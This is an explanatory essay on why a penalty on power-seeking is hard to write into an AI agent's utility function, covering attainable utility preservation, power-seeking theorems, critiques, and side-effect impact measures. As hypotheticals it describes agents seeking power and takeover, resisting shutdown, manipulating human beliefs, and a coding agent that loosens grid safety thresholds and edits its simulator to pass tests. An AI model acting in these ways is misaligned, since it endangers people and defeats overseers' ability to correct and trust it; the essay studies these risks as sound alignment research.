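# Why a penalty on power-seeking is hard to write into a utility function

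## The proposal to subtract a penalty for power

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score well on an objective. The objective is often a reward function, a rule that gives a number at each step, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of those numbers. It gives no weight to anything the rule leaves out. An agent rewarded only for making widgets gains nothing by leaving the power station in other people's hands, and it loses something if more electricity means more widgets. In this literature, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Researchers worry that an agent with nearly any goal would do better with more power, at the expense of the people who have it now.

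One proposed remedy leaves the task as it is and puts a price on the power. Instead of maximising the task reward R, the agent maximises

R − λ × (power gained)

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the designers choose. The subtracted quantity is the penalty term. With λ at zero the agent is back where it started, and with an enormous λ it may do nothing useful at all. Somewhere in between, the hope goes, it makes widgets in the ordinary way and takes over nothing. The inventor of a leading penalty of this kind has since come to doubt that anyone can write the term cleanly for a very capable agent.

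### A short sentence in place of a long list

The idea grew out of a more everyday problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designers can add a negative reward for that, but the robot could also damage the electrical socket or the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. The designers want the robot to do the task within the bounds of common sense, but nobody has specified what common sense requires.

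So Amodei and colleagues looked for something general to penalise. One candidate was change to the environment, and another was influence. For example, they would prefer that the cleaning robot keep its water bucket out of the server room even when it doesn't plan to mop there. A penalty on influence penalises the capacity to do harm, before any harm happens. A penalty on power applies the same idea to agents that could do much greater harm.

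*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify. A penalty for power is attractive because it seems to avoid that problem. The instruction "Make widgets and do not take over" is only seven words long. It also seems to need no theory of what is good for people, since people who keep control of their affairs can pursue whatever they value and correct the machine when it gets something wrong.

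A penalty that can be stated in one short sentence may not stay short as a formula. In an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor suspected that a working penalty would need much the same human input as value learning, in which a system infers what people want. Designers could then do the value learning and drop the penalty. The contributor called this more an impression than a belief, but it is the right concern, because the penalty saves no work if defining "take over" already requires specifying most of what is complicated about human values.

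### The formal vocabulary in one small workshop

Most arguments about power penalties use a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. A made-up example of a workshop is enough to illustrate them.

A robot is always in one of two *states*: at the *bench*, where it has one machine, or in the *plant*, where it controls every machine in the building. At each step it picks an *action*. At the bench, "make" produces one widget for a reward of 1 and leaves the robot where it is, while "expand" earns nothing on that step but moves the robot to the plant, where "make" earns 3 per step from then on. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state. A *discount factor*, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a widget one step away counts 0.9 and a widget two steps away counts 0.81. Developers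 train real systems in a similar way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the typical training of modern agentic systems as a search for a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

V∗ of a state is the largest total the robot can get from there. From the plant it is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which comes to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Q∗ of an action in a state is the total the robot gets if it takes that action now and does as well as possible afterwards:

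Q∗(state, action) = reward now + γ × V∗(next state)

V∗ of a state is the largest Q∗ of any action available there. At the bench, "expand" has a Q∗ of 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, while making widgets at the bench forever brings only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. So the best policy expands at once, although the reward function has no term for control of the building. A very short-sighted robot, with γ below one third, would stay at the bench. Researchers also compute V∗ for goals other than the agent's own. They call the result *attainable utility*, meaning how much of a given goal the agent could achieve from its current state if it pursued that goal as well as possible.

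If expanding counts as a power gain of size P, the penalty subtracts λP from the robot's utility when it expands. Expanding is then worth 27 − λP and staying put is worth 10, so the robot stays put once λP exceeds 17. If the plant yielded 30 per step instead of 3, λP would have to exceed 260. The penalty has to exceed whatever the power is worth to the agent, and the designers of a very capable agent may not know what that is.

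Defining P is harder than setting λ. The workshop contains exactly one action that gains power, and that action is labelled. Outside the workshop, control accumulates through ordinary steps such as a loan, a software update or a persuasive e-mail, so P has to be a formula that gives a large value to dangerous combinations of such steps, even when no one has identified them in advance.

### Alex Turner's two hopes

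Alex Turner developed attainable utility preservation (AUP) as a graduate student at Oregon State University. AUP penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner distinguished two things one might want from such a penalty.

The following evidence all bears on the modest hope that a robot working among breakable things will break fewer of them. Turner thought the prospects for this were decent because, in the settings he and his colleagues had tried, penalised agents could still do their tasks, and nobody had to write boxes or vases into the penalty. His thesis the next year, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports conservative, option-preserving behaviour in toy gridworlds (small worlds made of squares) and in more complex environments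 based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules.

The ambitious hope is that a penalty could restrain a very capable system with an incomplete objective, so that it does something fairly good without changing the world too much. Turner said that the greatest loss in that case would come from the AI taking power, and that broken vases would be minor by comparison. He said the penalty would therefore have to stop the agent from wanting to take power, and he was "leaning against there being a clean way of doing that" within utility maximisation.

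Turner gave three reasons for pessimism. The first was competition. If designers could set how much impact an AI could have, rival firms would each raise the limit a little, and one of them would raise it too far, even if the formula worked. The second was that a penalty does nothing about inner alignment, the problem of whether training yields a system that pursues the written objective at all. Only the third concerns the form of the objective. An agent that maximises over outcomes considers everything it could bring about and selects whatever scores highest, and Turner thought that very few objective functions would give the highest score to a non-catastrophic outcome.

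Turner left open the possibility that some measure of the agent's ability to pursue its *main* goal would make sense, one that penalized the agent for increasing that ability enormously but not for actually making widgets. His 2021 view was a considered guess from someone who had tried, not a proof of impossibility.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Nobody can write a penalty on power" can mean that no suitable utility function exists, that one exists but nobody is able to write it down, or that people can write one that looks right but goes wrong when a capable agent optimises it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

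A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. If the function can depend on everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, then the claim that no utility function produces good behaviour is false, because some such function fits any behaviour. The claim is substantive only for a narrower class of functions. The important class is end-state utility functions, which depend only on the final state of the world and not on how it came about.

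On whether anyone could write a suitable function down, Marklund and colleagues have the most exact result. In their model the designer has a true reward function over outcomes, and the agent, which knows its environment, maximises a proxy. They prove that if the agent's average performance stays above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward function. Here p measures attainability: take the probability that a capable agent aiming at some particular outcome could bring it about, average it over environments, and use the figure for the most attainable outcome. When p is tiny, the designer has to supply a long list of fallbacks. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the safety threshold with roughly what an agent achieves by optimising an arbitrary objective,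 and it grows as arbitrary optimisation comes closer to producing worthless worlds.

The size of the bound depends on the figures assumed. With the threshold at 0.5, the arbitrary optimiser at 0.001 and p at one in a billion (figures chosen purely for illustration), D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach millions or billions of terabytes in their example by supposing that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome. For D to be that large, safe outcomes must be an almost unimaginably small fraction of all outcomes. They may be, but the theorem takes that fraction as given. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting a single judgement cover a whole cluster of similar outcomes, and the bound has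 the same form.

The model's proxy also differs from a penalty on power in how it relates to the environment. The proxy scores outcomes and, once the true reward function is given, does not depend on the environment. A power term built from attainable utility does, because it refers to what the agent could do there. A short formula might therefore get its detail from the environment, with little from the designers. That possibility is nearly all of the proposal's appeal, and a theorem about how much designers must supply does not rule it out. The case against the penalty therefore depends more on the claim that optimisation spoils whatever people write.

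Marklund and colleagues give a thought experiment for that claim. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. The reward is short, sensible and easy to write, and an incompetent agent would do little harm with it, because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

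A milder problem appears when researchers write power into the objective directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a system that "softly" raises an aggregate measure of *human* power, favouring better actions without always choosing the best one. By definition, the system does not disempower humans. Yet the paper lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs, and sometimes a refusal to be destroyed or even paused, among its possible emergent effects. The evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from an analysis of simplified situations and one gridworld experiment, but a safeguard against loss of control ought to remove these effects.

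### The case in three premises

The case against a clean penalty is scattered over many works. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Every formula for power differs somewhere from what people mean by power.
2. A capable optimiser finds those differences and prefers them.
3. Accepting correction is not a ranking of end states.

The support for premise 1 consists mostly of failed proposals. An early one used *empowerment*, which measures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the future state of its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues noticed that an agent with a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses has only one bit of empowerment, because it can either press the button or not. If someone writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even though it may affect almost nothing else.

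The workshop example also poses a problem if the formula penalizes the robot's ability to make widgets, as Turner's suggestion might be read. That ability is already 27 at the bench, because the robot could expand at any time, and it is 30 in the plant, so taking over the building raises it by only one ninth. A λ above about 5.7 would still deter the robot from taking over, but it would penalize any harmless improvement that raised the ability by 3 just as heavily.

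There may also be no correct ranking of options by power for the formula to match. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), no notion of power that very different goals would all favour as a means can rank an agent's options in many situations. A formula that gives every option a number ranks them anyway. None of this proves that the premise holds in every case, and Amodei and colleagues saw empowerment as an encouraging sign that simple measures can capture very general notions of influence.

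A mismatch between the formula and what we mean by power is harmless if the agent never finds a case where the two differ, but premise 2 gives reason to expect that it will. The agent does best where task reward is high and *measured* power is low, so its search favors plans that bring great real power while measuring low. Amodei and colleagues observed that an agent penalized for empowerment may even smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The better the agent searches, the more this matters, so premise 2 threatens the ambitious hope far more than the modest one.

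An imperfect penalty could be enough if people noticed its loopholes, switched the agent off and repaired it. Turner had something like this in mind for AUP, and he agreed on AXRP that AUP is useful only if the agent is to some degree *corrigible*, meaning willing to be shut down or changed by its overseers, without resisting or manipulating them. He also said that a sufficiently capable AUP agent should not be called corrigible. The corrigibility must therefore come from some other source, and premise 3 rules out the most convenient one, an end-state utility function. The world can end up the same whether overseers left the agent running because they judged it safe or because it talked them out of switching it off, and a function that depends only on the end state must then give both cases the same value.

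## What power is, and why most goals reward gaining it

Money increases a person's ability to achieve almost any goal, and imprisonment reduces it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner quantifies this idea by averaging the agent's attainable utility over a collection of goals.

### Average attainable utility

In the workshop, rewards depended on actions. Turner attaches them to states instead, so a goal R pays R(s) for each step that the agent spends in state s. His formula is

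Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V∗_R(s) − R(s)]

where V∗_R(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can get from s if R is its goal. Turner subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that reward. The later rewards carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total back into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

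Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Left leads to a single end state, where it will stay forever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can reach any one of three end states. Each end state's reward is a separate random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient (γ is so close to 1) that only its final state matters. If it turns left, it gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. If it turns right, it gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, because the highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1). These averages are the power of the two positions. The highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be in any end state, and three of the four are on the right, so turning right is best for three goals in four.

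At the fork, the agent can still reach all four end states. Turning right lowers its power from 4/5 to 3/4, but turning left would lower it more. Turner therefore counts an action as power-seeking only in comparison with another action. A penalty on gaining power must also specify a comparison. Turning right would be penalized if compared with turning left, but not if compared with the agent's power at the fork.

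Turner compares his measure with a version of empowerment defined as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. The two measures agree at the fork, where going left gives an empowerment of 0 bits and going right gives about 1.6 bits.

The two measures disagree elsewhere. Turner describes a small environment where empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. In another of his examples, roughly, there are two buildings, and in each an agent enters one of two rooms and then leaves by one of two doors. In the first building each room has its own door, while in the second both rooms open onto both doors. The agent can reach two positions at the first step and two at the second in either building,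 so empowerment is the same in both. But the agent can choose the better room and the better door separately only in the second building. With uniform draws again, and with the room and the door counting equally, the best route is worth about 1.23 on average in the first building and 1.33 in the second. Turner's measure reflects this difference, though he allows that someone could adjust empowerment to do so too.

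The button that cuts the electricity to a million houses is also a problem for Turner's formula. In a model with two end states, lights on and lights off, the agent gets the better of two draws, so its power is 2/3. A switch for a desk lamp also gives 2/3. The formula assigns more power to the button than to the lamp switch only if the goals in the collection put more weight on the houses, or if the model also represents what an agent can do in a city without electricity.

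### Which goals, whose power, and how much skill

Power depends heavily on which collection of goals is used to measure it. If every goal in the collection rewards only the left end state, left has a power of 1 and right has a power of 0. Turner points out that some collections give the greatest power even to a state in which the agent has shut down permanently. He avoids this problem in his theorems by counting over many collections at once, but a penalty term needs one number at each step, so its designers have to choose one collection. If they include every goal that anyone could define over states of the world, most of the goals will concern things like the exact arrangement of dust on a shelf. If they include only goals that resemble human concerns, they again have to specify what people care about.

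The formula also describes only one agent's power. A robot that breaks the vase in its path rules out every future with an intact vase, so by the formula it loses a little power, and Turner notes that optimal policies will tend not to break the vase immediately. But the robot loses only the ability to pursue goals about vases. It can still move boxes, charge its battery and resist people as well as before. The owner has lost a vase, and the robot's power reflects that loss only to the extent that the collection includes goals like the owner's.

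Designers could apply the formula to the humans instead. They would then need a model of what people can do and know, and of how the robot will respond to whatever people try. If the model assumes that the robot will cooperate, people's attainable utility may look high even when the robot controls every machine in the building. The robot's gain in power also doesn't always equal people's loss. An agent that discovers a new drug may make everyone more able, and one may kill a patient without gaining anything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* leaves open when, or whether, agents that seek power in the formal sense disempower others. Giving an agent the objective of raising human power directly is a separate proposal with its own problems.

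V∗ ignores the agent's skill, because it is what the agent would get from the *best* policy, even if the agent has no way of finding that policy. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner therefore offers a second version of the formula, which uses the best policy the agent *knows* for each goal. He illustrates it with an environment of five end states, two of which can each be reached only through one specific action among an astronomical number. With uniform draws, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. If it learns how to reach the three easy end states, its power rises to 3/4, and once it knows how to reach all five, its power is 5/6, even though nothing outside the agent has changed.

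Neither version works well as a penalty. Under the first, an agent that works out how to break into a bank's computers gains no power, because the break-in was always among its possible policies. The second counts the discovery as a gain in power, but it also penalizes ordinary learning. An agent designing a better solar cell will probably begin by reading about materials science, which helps with many goals. Turner responds to this kind of worry by saying that a penalty is a trade-off and not a ban, so the agent may still read the textbook if the power it gains is small. That is a fair answer as long as the formula penalizes reading textbooks much less than learning to break into computers. Getting better at the task will always raise *some* attainable utility, namely that of the task itself.

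### What the theorems prove

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. Turner's theorems prove one version of this idea. He takes any reward function, shuffles which state gets which reward in every possible way, and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each option, so he doesn't have to choose a collection of goals.

The rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be arranged on the four end states of the fork in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 arrangements and on the right in 18, so right is the best choice three times as often as left. The same is true for any four distinct rewards. The general proof relies on swapping end states. The options on the right contain a relabelled copy of the options on the left, since the left end state can be exchanged with one of the right ones. Whenever a reward function makes left the best choice, the exchanged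 version makes right the best choice. Different left-favouring functions have different exchanged versions, so the functions that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

This gives Turner two main kinds of result. In the first, one action gives the agent a copy of the options that another action would give, plus some more, and neither set is reachable by other means. Keeping the larger set then tends to be optimal and to bring more power. This holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. The second needs less symmetry and applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final states (more exactly, repeating cycles), and tend not to end up in any one particular state.

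These models often represent shutdown as a single state. Turner's example is Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is immediately to the player's left, moving left leads to one "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of final configurations reachable. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions on the game's states, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

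The theorems assume an optimal policy and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The results about average reward concern where the agent ends up, so it may still pass through a state where it tends not to stay. An action that leads to more power can also be optimal for fewer goals. In one small environment that Turner constructs, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only one goal in three because the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

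Turner gives an informal argument, not a proof, that agents tend to accumulate money, computers or territory. An agent with a million dollars and two years can reach many more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months, so agents that care about the far future should tend to want nearly everything. He calls this speculation, but it is the most important step for a theory of takeover.

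### Satisficers and other retargetable agents

An agent can favor the choice that leads to more outcomes without being optimal. Turner's example is a satisficer, which picks at random among all outcomes whose reward reaches some threshold. Suppose one outcome lies on the left and three on the right, the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, and the threshold is 4. In half of the 24 ways to arrange the rewards, both acceptable outcomes are on the right, so the satisficer always goes right. In the other half, there is one on each side, and it is equally likely to go either way. No arrangement makes left more likely than right.

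*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, describes the general property behind this. A decision procedure takes some setting, such as a utility function, and yields a probability for each set of outcomes. It is *retargetable* from set A to set B if, whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, some permutation of that setting makes B more likely than A. If n different permutations always do this, and the new settings they produce are all distinct, then among the permuted versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In a simplified Pac-Man with one outcome for death and two for survival (eating a cherry or eating an apple), settings that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least two to one.

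Procedures that pick the worst outcome are retargetable, and so are procedures that ignore their setting and choose an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a simple learning algorithm at the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game. The algorithm tries the five available first actions, one of which is going down a ladder, and then adopts the one that seems to give the most reward. For every setting that leads it down the ladder, at least four lead it to a different action.

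The results imply a tendency to seek power only in agents competent enough to steer towards distant outcomes. In the last example, if the player will die unless it goes down the ladder, a procedure that can be retargeted among immediate actions tends to choose death, whereas one that can be retargeted among distant outcomes tends to choose survival, because most of those outcomes require it. Similarly, a Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten, but one that picks a final state at random and knows how to reach it must first stay alive.

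Some decision procedures are not retargetable. A trivial one always chooses death, whatever its setting. A more useful one is imitation, since a system that copies people tends to do what people do, and no utility function redirects it. But an agent that chooses only by expected utility has no such tendency, even if it doesn't maximise. Telling the agent to settle for a hundred widgets is therefore not an easy way around the difficulty of writing a penalty, because the outcomes that require power still outnumber those that don't.

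### From keeping options open to catastrophe

An incentive to gain power does not by itself show that an agent would harm anyone. Turner proposed the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which says that goals out of line with human interests tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of the incentive to gain power. When one agent takes resources, others lose them, so an agent with no particular interest in people may still ruin them while pursuing another goal.

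If the conjecture is true, it strongly supports the penalty, because an agent with nothing to gain from power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe. But the conjecture only describes a tendency, so it allows exceptions. For example, a health assistant might use a measure of sickness that is lowest when the patient is dead. It would then have a reason to kill the patient, even though doing so would gain it no power and may well get it switched off. Turner has accepted that such an agent might do bad things, but maintains that a single death is not a catastrophe in his sense. The same defect would be harder to dismiss in a system that looked after everyone's health.

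In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad examines the gap between the proofs and such conclusions. He raises five challenges, which he calls premise shifting, the wise fool problem, designer neutrality, threat durability and amorality.

The plainest challenge is premise shifting. An argument that AI will disempower humanity needs agents that pursue power *to a degree* that would permanently disempower people. The theorems establish only the much weaker claim that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. He cites formal work by Dmitri Gallow in which disempowering humans may even reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact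 with. This challenge succeeds against the theorems taken alone, because Turner had marked the step to resources as conjecture and the later results on retargetable procedures do not establish it.

The wise fool problem is that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to think about reasons for not doing so. Thorstad doubts that simple reinforcement learning captures how a sophisticated system would deliberate. This doubt has less force against the narrower claim about power penalties, which concerns an agent assumed to maximise what its designers wrote. As Turner points out, such an agent may understand what people wanted and still do something else, because its objective gives their wishes no weight. Thorstad's doubt does bear directly on whether anyone will build agents like that.

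Thorstad illustrates his objection about threat durability by replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something like counting sheep in each. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by Turner's theorem most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad sees a dilemma for Turner. If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix. If they would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

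The second objection is the stronger one. An agent that wants widgets has no reason to enter Dreamland, because there are no widgets there. The extra states matter only if their rewards vary independently, and a goal that anyone would write down is unlikely to reward counting one sheep over another. Similarly, if the three end states on the right of the fork differ only in ways that don't affect the reward, they count as one outcome, and the three-to-one advantage disappears.

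Turner himself concedes that it is unrealistic to assume that the reward functions people might specify include every shuffled version of each one. Developers reward features that a program can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Most shuffles of such a reward are enormously complicated, assigning high and low values to states by no simple rule, and nobody would write them.

Turner then redid the analysis for rewards that add up weighted features, and found that the outcome depends on the features. With some choices the tendency towards more options becomes stronger, and with others the theorems give no result. In one of his cases, an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II and is rewarded with a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. The theory predicts that the agent learns to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative, and learns nothing if they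 are all zero. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to gather that resource, and therefore to survive. Turner reports no training runs for these predictions, but they are easy to believe. Designers usually reward an agent for having or making something. So the worry remains even though the theorems are now much less general, and it rightly depends on which rewards people are likely to write.

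### Whether rare means hard to find

The fact that most utility functions reward power does not show that nobody can write one that doesn't. Thorstad's remaining challenges, designer neutrality and amorality, both bear on this inference. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function, but we want to know what will happen given their choices. Turner acknowledges this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that we should expect an *arbitrary* reward function to favour power when his conditions hold, but adds that designers usually try to specify a good one.

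Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffle the true moral values of these acts, most of the shuffled versions rank something other than helping highest. That gives no reason to expect a decent agent to mug her. The same goes for a perfect power penalty, if there is one. If we shuffle the values it assigns to the possible outcomes, most of the results will favour gaining power in the environments that the theorems cover. The count of shuffles is the same whether the original function was excellent or dreadful, so it cannot show that the excellent one does not exist or that nobody can find it.

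Rarity alone also doesn't make a safe utility function hard to find. Suppose an environment has a million end states and exactly one is safe. A designer who knows which one it is can give it a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and naming that state takes only about 20 bits. Similarly, working programs are a tiny share of all strings of characters, yet people write them every day. A rare thing is hard to find when the searcher can't describe it or can't recognise it. People disagree about whether this is true of safe utility functions, and counting those functions doesn't settle the question.

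The number of end states does matter when a designer controls only part of the objective. In the fork example, the designer might fix the reward of the left end state at 0.9 but have no influence over the others, which remain uniform draws. Left is then still best 73 per cent of the time with three end states on the right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but only about one time in two hundred with fifty. If the designer could fix the left reward above 1, higher than any draw can reach, left would always be best, however many alternatives there were.

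A penalty on power is an attempt at that second kind of control. It is meant to lower the value of every outcome that requires power, including those no one has thought of, so that their number no longer matters. Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem indicates when this would fail, because it also applies when only some settings are plausible, as long as those include enough of the swapped versions. Whether they do depends on which mistakes the designers are likely to make. Slightly misjudging the value of a widget swaps nothing, but if their formula for power overlooks a whole way of acquiring it, all the outcomes reached that way keep their full value, and there are likely to be a great many of them.

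## How side-effect penalties are built, and where they go wrong

The most developed attempts at such a penalty are *impact measures*, formulas for how much an agent has changed the world or its own abilities. Researchers designed them mostly with broken vases in mind, but a penalty on power needs the same parts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

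task reward − λ × d(actual state; baseline state)

where the baseline state is an imagined alternative to the actual one and d is the distance between the two. Designers therefore have to choose a baseline, a distance and a weight λ.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because many tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the second or two an agent saves by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

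### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works when only the agent changes the environment, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. Eating the dish permanently changes the world from its starting state, so the formula penalizes the agent even though the customer did the eating. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

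In their experiment, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it could get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. It learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. The results are averages over 20 runs, scaled so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. Two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried brought the score down to 0 when they used the starting state as the baseline, so the penalty made the agent's behaviour worse. The third avoided this only because it happened to stay at its maximum whatever the agent did, and so had no influence.

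A natural fix is to compare the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it, and every penalty with this baseline scored close to 1 in the restaurant. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose the belt carries a vase instead of sushi, and the agent is rewarded for removing the vase before it falls off the end and breaks. Once the agent has collected the reward, the intact vase differs from the baseline, in which the vase broke, so the penalty applies at every further step. In the experiment, the agents with most of these penalties took the vase off the belt and then put it back.

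The same logic has much worse results in medicine. Suppose an agent earns a reward for curing a patient's cancer. The patient would have died if the agent had done nothing, so the patient's survival after the cure counts as a side effect. The agent can return the world to the baseline by letting the patient die of something else.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives a penalty only when it moves the vase, and from then on the baseline includes the rescued vase. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well on the conveyor belt, in both the sushi and the vase versions.

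The one-step baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the fall is part of what would happen anyway. So researchers use a model of the world to predict what happens if the agent takes its latest action and then does nothing, and compare that with what the model predicts if the agent skips that action and does nothing from then on.

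*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with a short example that even this can fail. An agent has to leave the house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the prediction includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized, and it can't avoid this penalty if it is to get to the shop. But once it is outside with the door open, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so it can walk away with no further penalty and has no reason to close the door. If the formula penalizes every change and not only losses, closing the door is itself penalized, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

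An agent can undo its own effects by closing the door or by putting the vase back on the belt. We want it to do the first but not the second, and the one-step baseline discourages both. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the baseline of inaction from the start and using the task reward to distinguish the two cases. The designers would reward the agent for every step the vase is off the belt, instead of once for removing it. In the cancer example, they would reward it for each day the patient is alive.

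That would keep the patient alive, but it covers only the benefits that the designers thought to reward. A recovered patient goes back to work and spends money, which departs from a baseline in which the patient is dead, so the agent still has a reason to prevent it. The repair shortens the list of things the agent shouldn't do but adds to the list of things it should preserve, which has only one entry in the conveyor world.

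"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for one step means a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. A better default would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that it's hard to define such defaults without reference to the task. Random events cause another problem. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when this happens, or break the vase itself when it doesn't. Calculating the right penalty therefore requires knowing whether the person would have knocked over the vase on this occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

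### Measuring the distance

The oldest distance asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest attainable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. *Unreachability* is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has to break one egg pays nothing extra for setting fire to the kitchen.

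Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a box that blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box to the right, where it can still be pushed back, or take a shorter path and push it into a corner, where it stays forever. Either way, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because even if it pushes the box back, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Agents with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines and scored 0.

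*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, considers every state s and not only the baseline:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is larger for putting it there. Agents with this penalty scored close to 1.

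Suppose a room contains ten vases that the agent can break but not mend, nothing else matters, and the agent has unlimited time. At first it can reach all 1,024 combinations of intact and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the measure gives a distance of 1/2. Breaking a second raises the distance to 3/4, and breaking all ten raises it to just under 1. The measure therefore distinguishes one broken vase from ten, but the last nine together add less to the distance than the first.

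In the 2020 paper, reachability matters because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine that a random second task will follow the current one, and they reward the agent for staying able to do it. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and its value is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to get there.

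On its own, this reward brings back the sushi problem, because future tasks might involve the sushi. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary second agent, which starts from the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the value becomes γ to the power of the larger of the two step counts. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the second agent never reaches a goal that includes it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the world contains no chance events. In such worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

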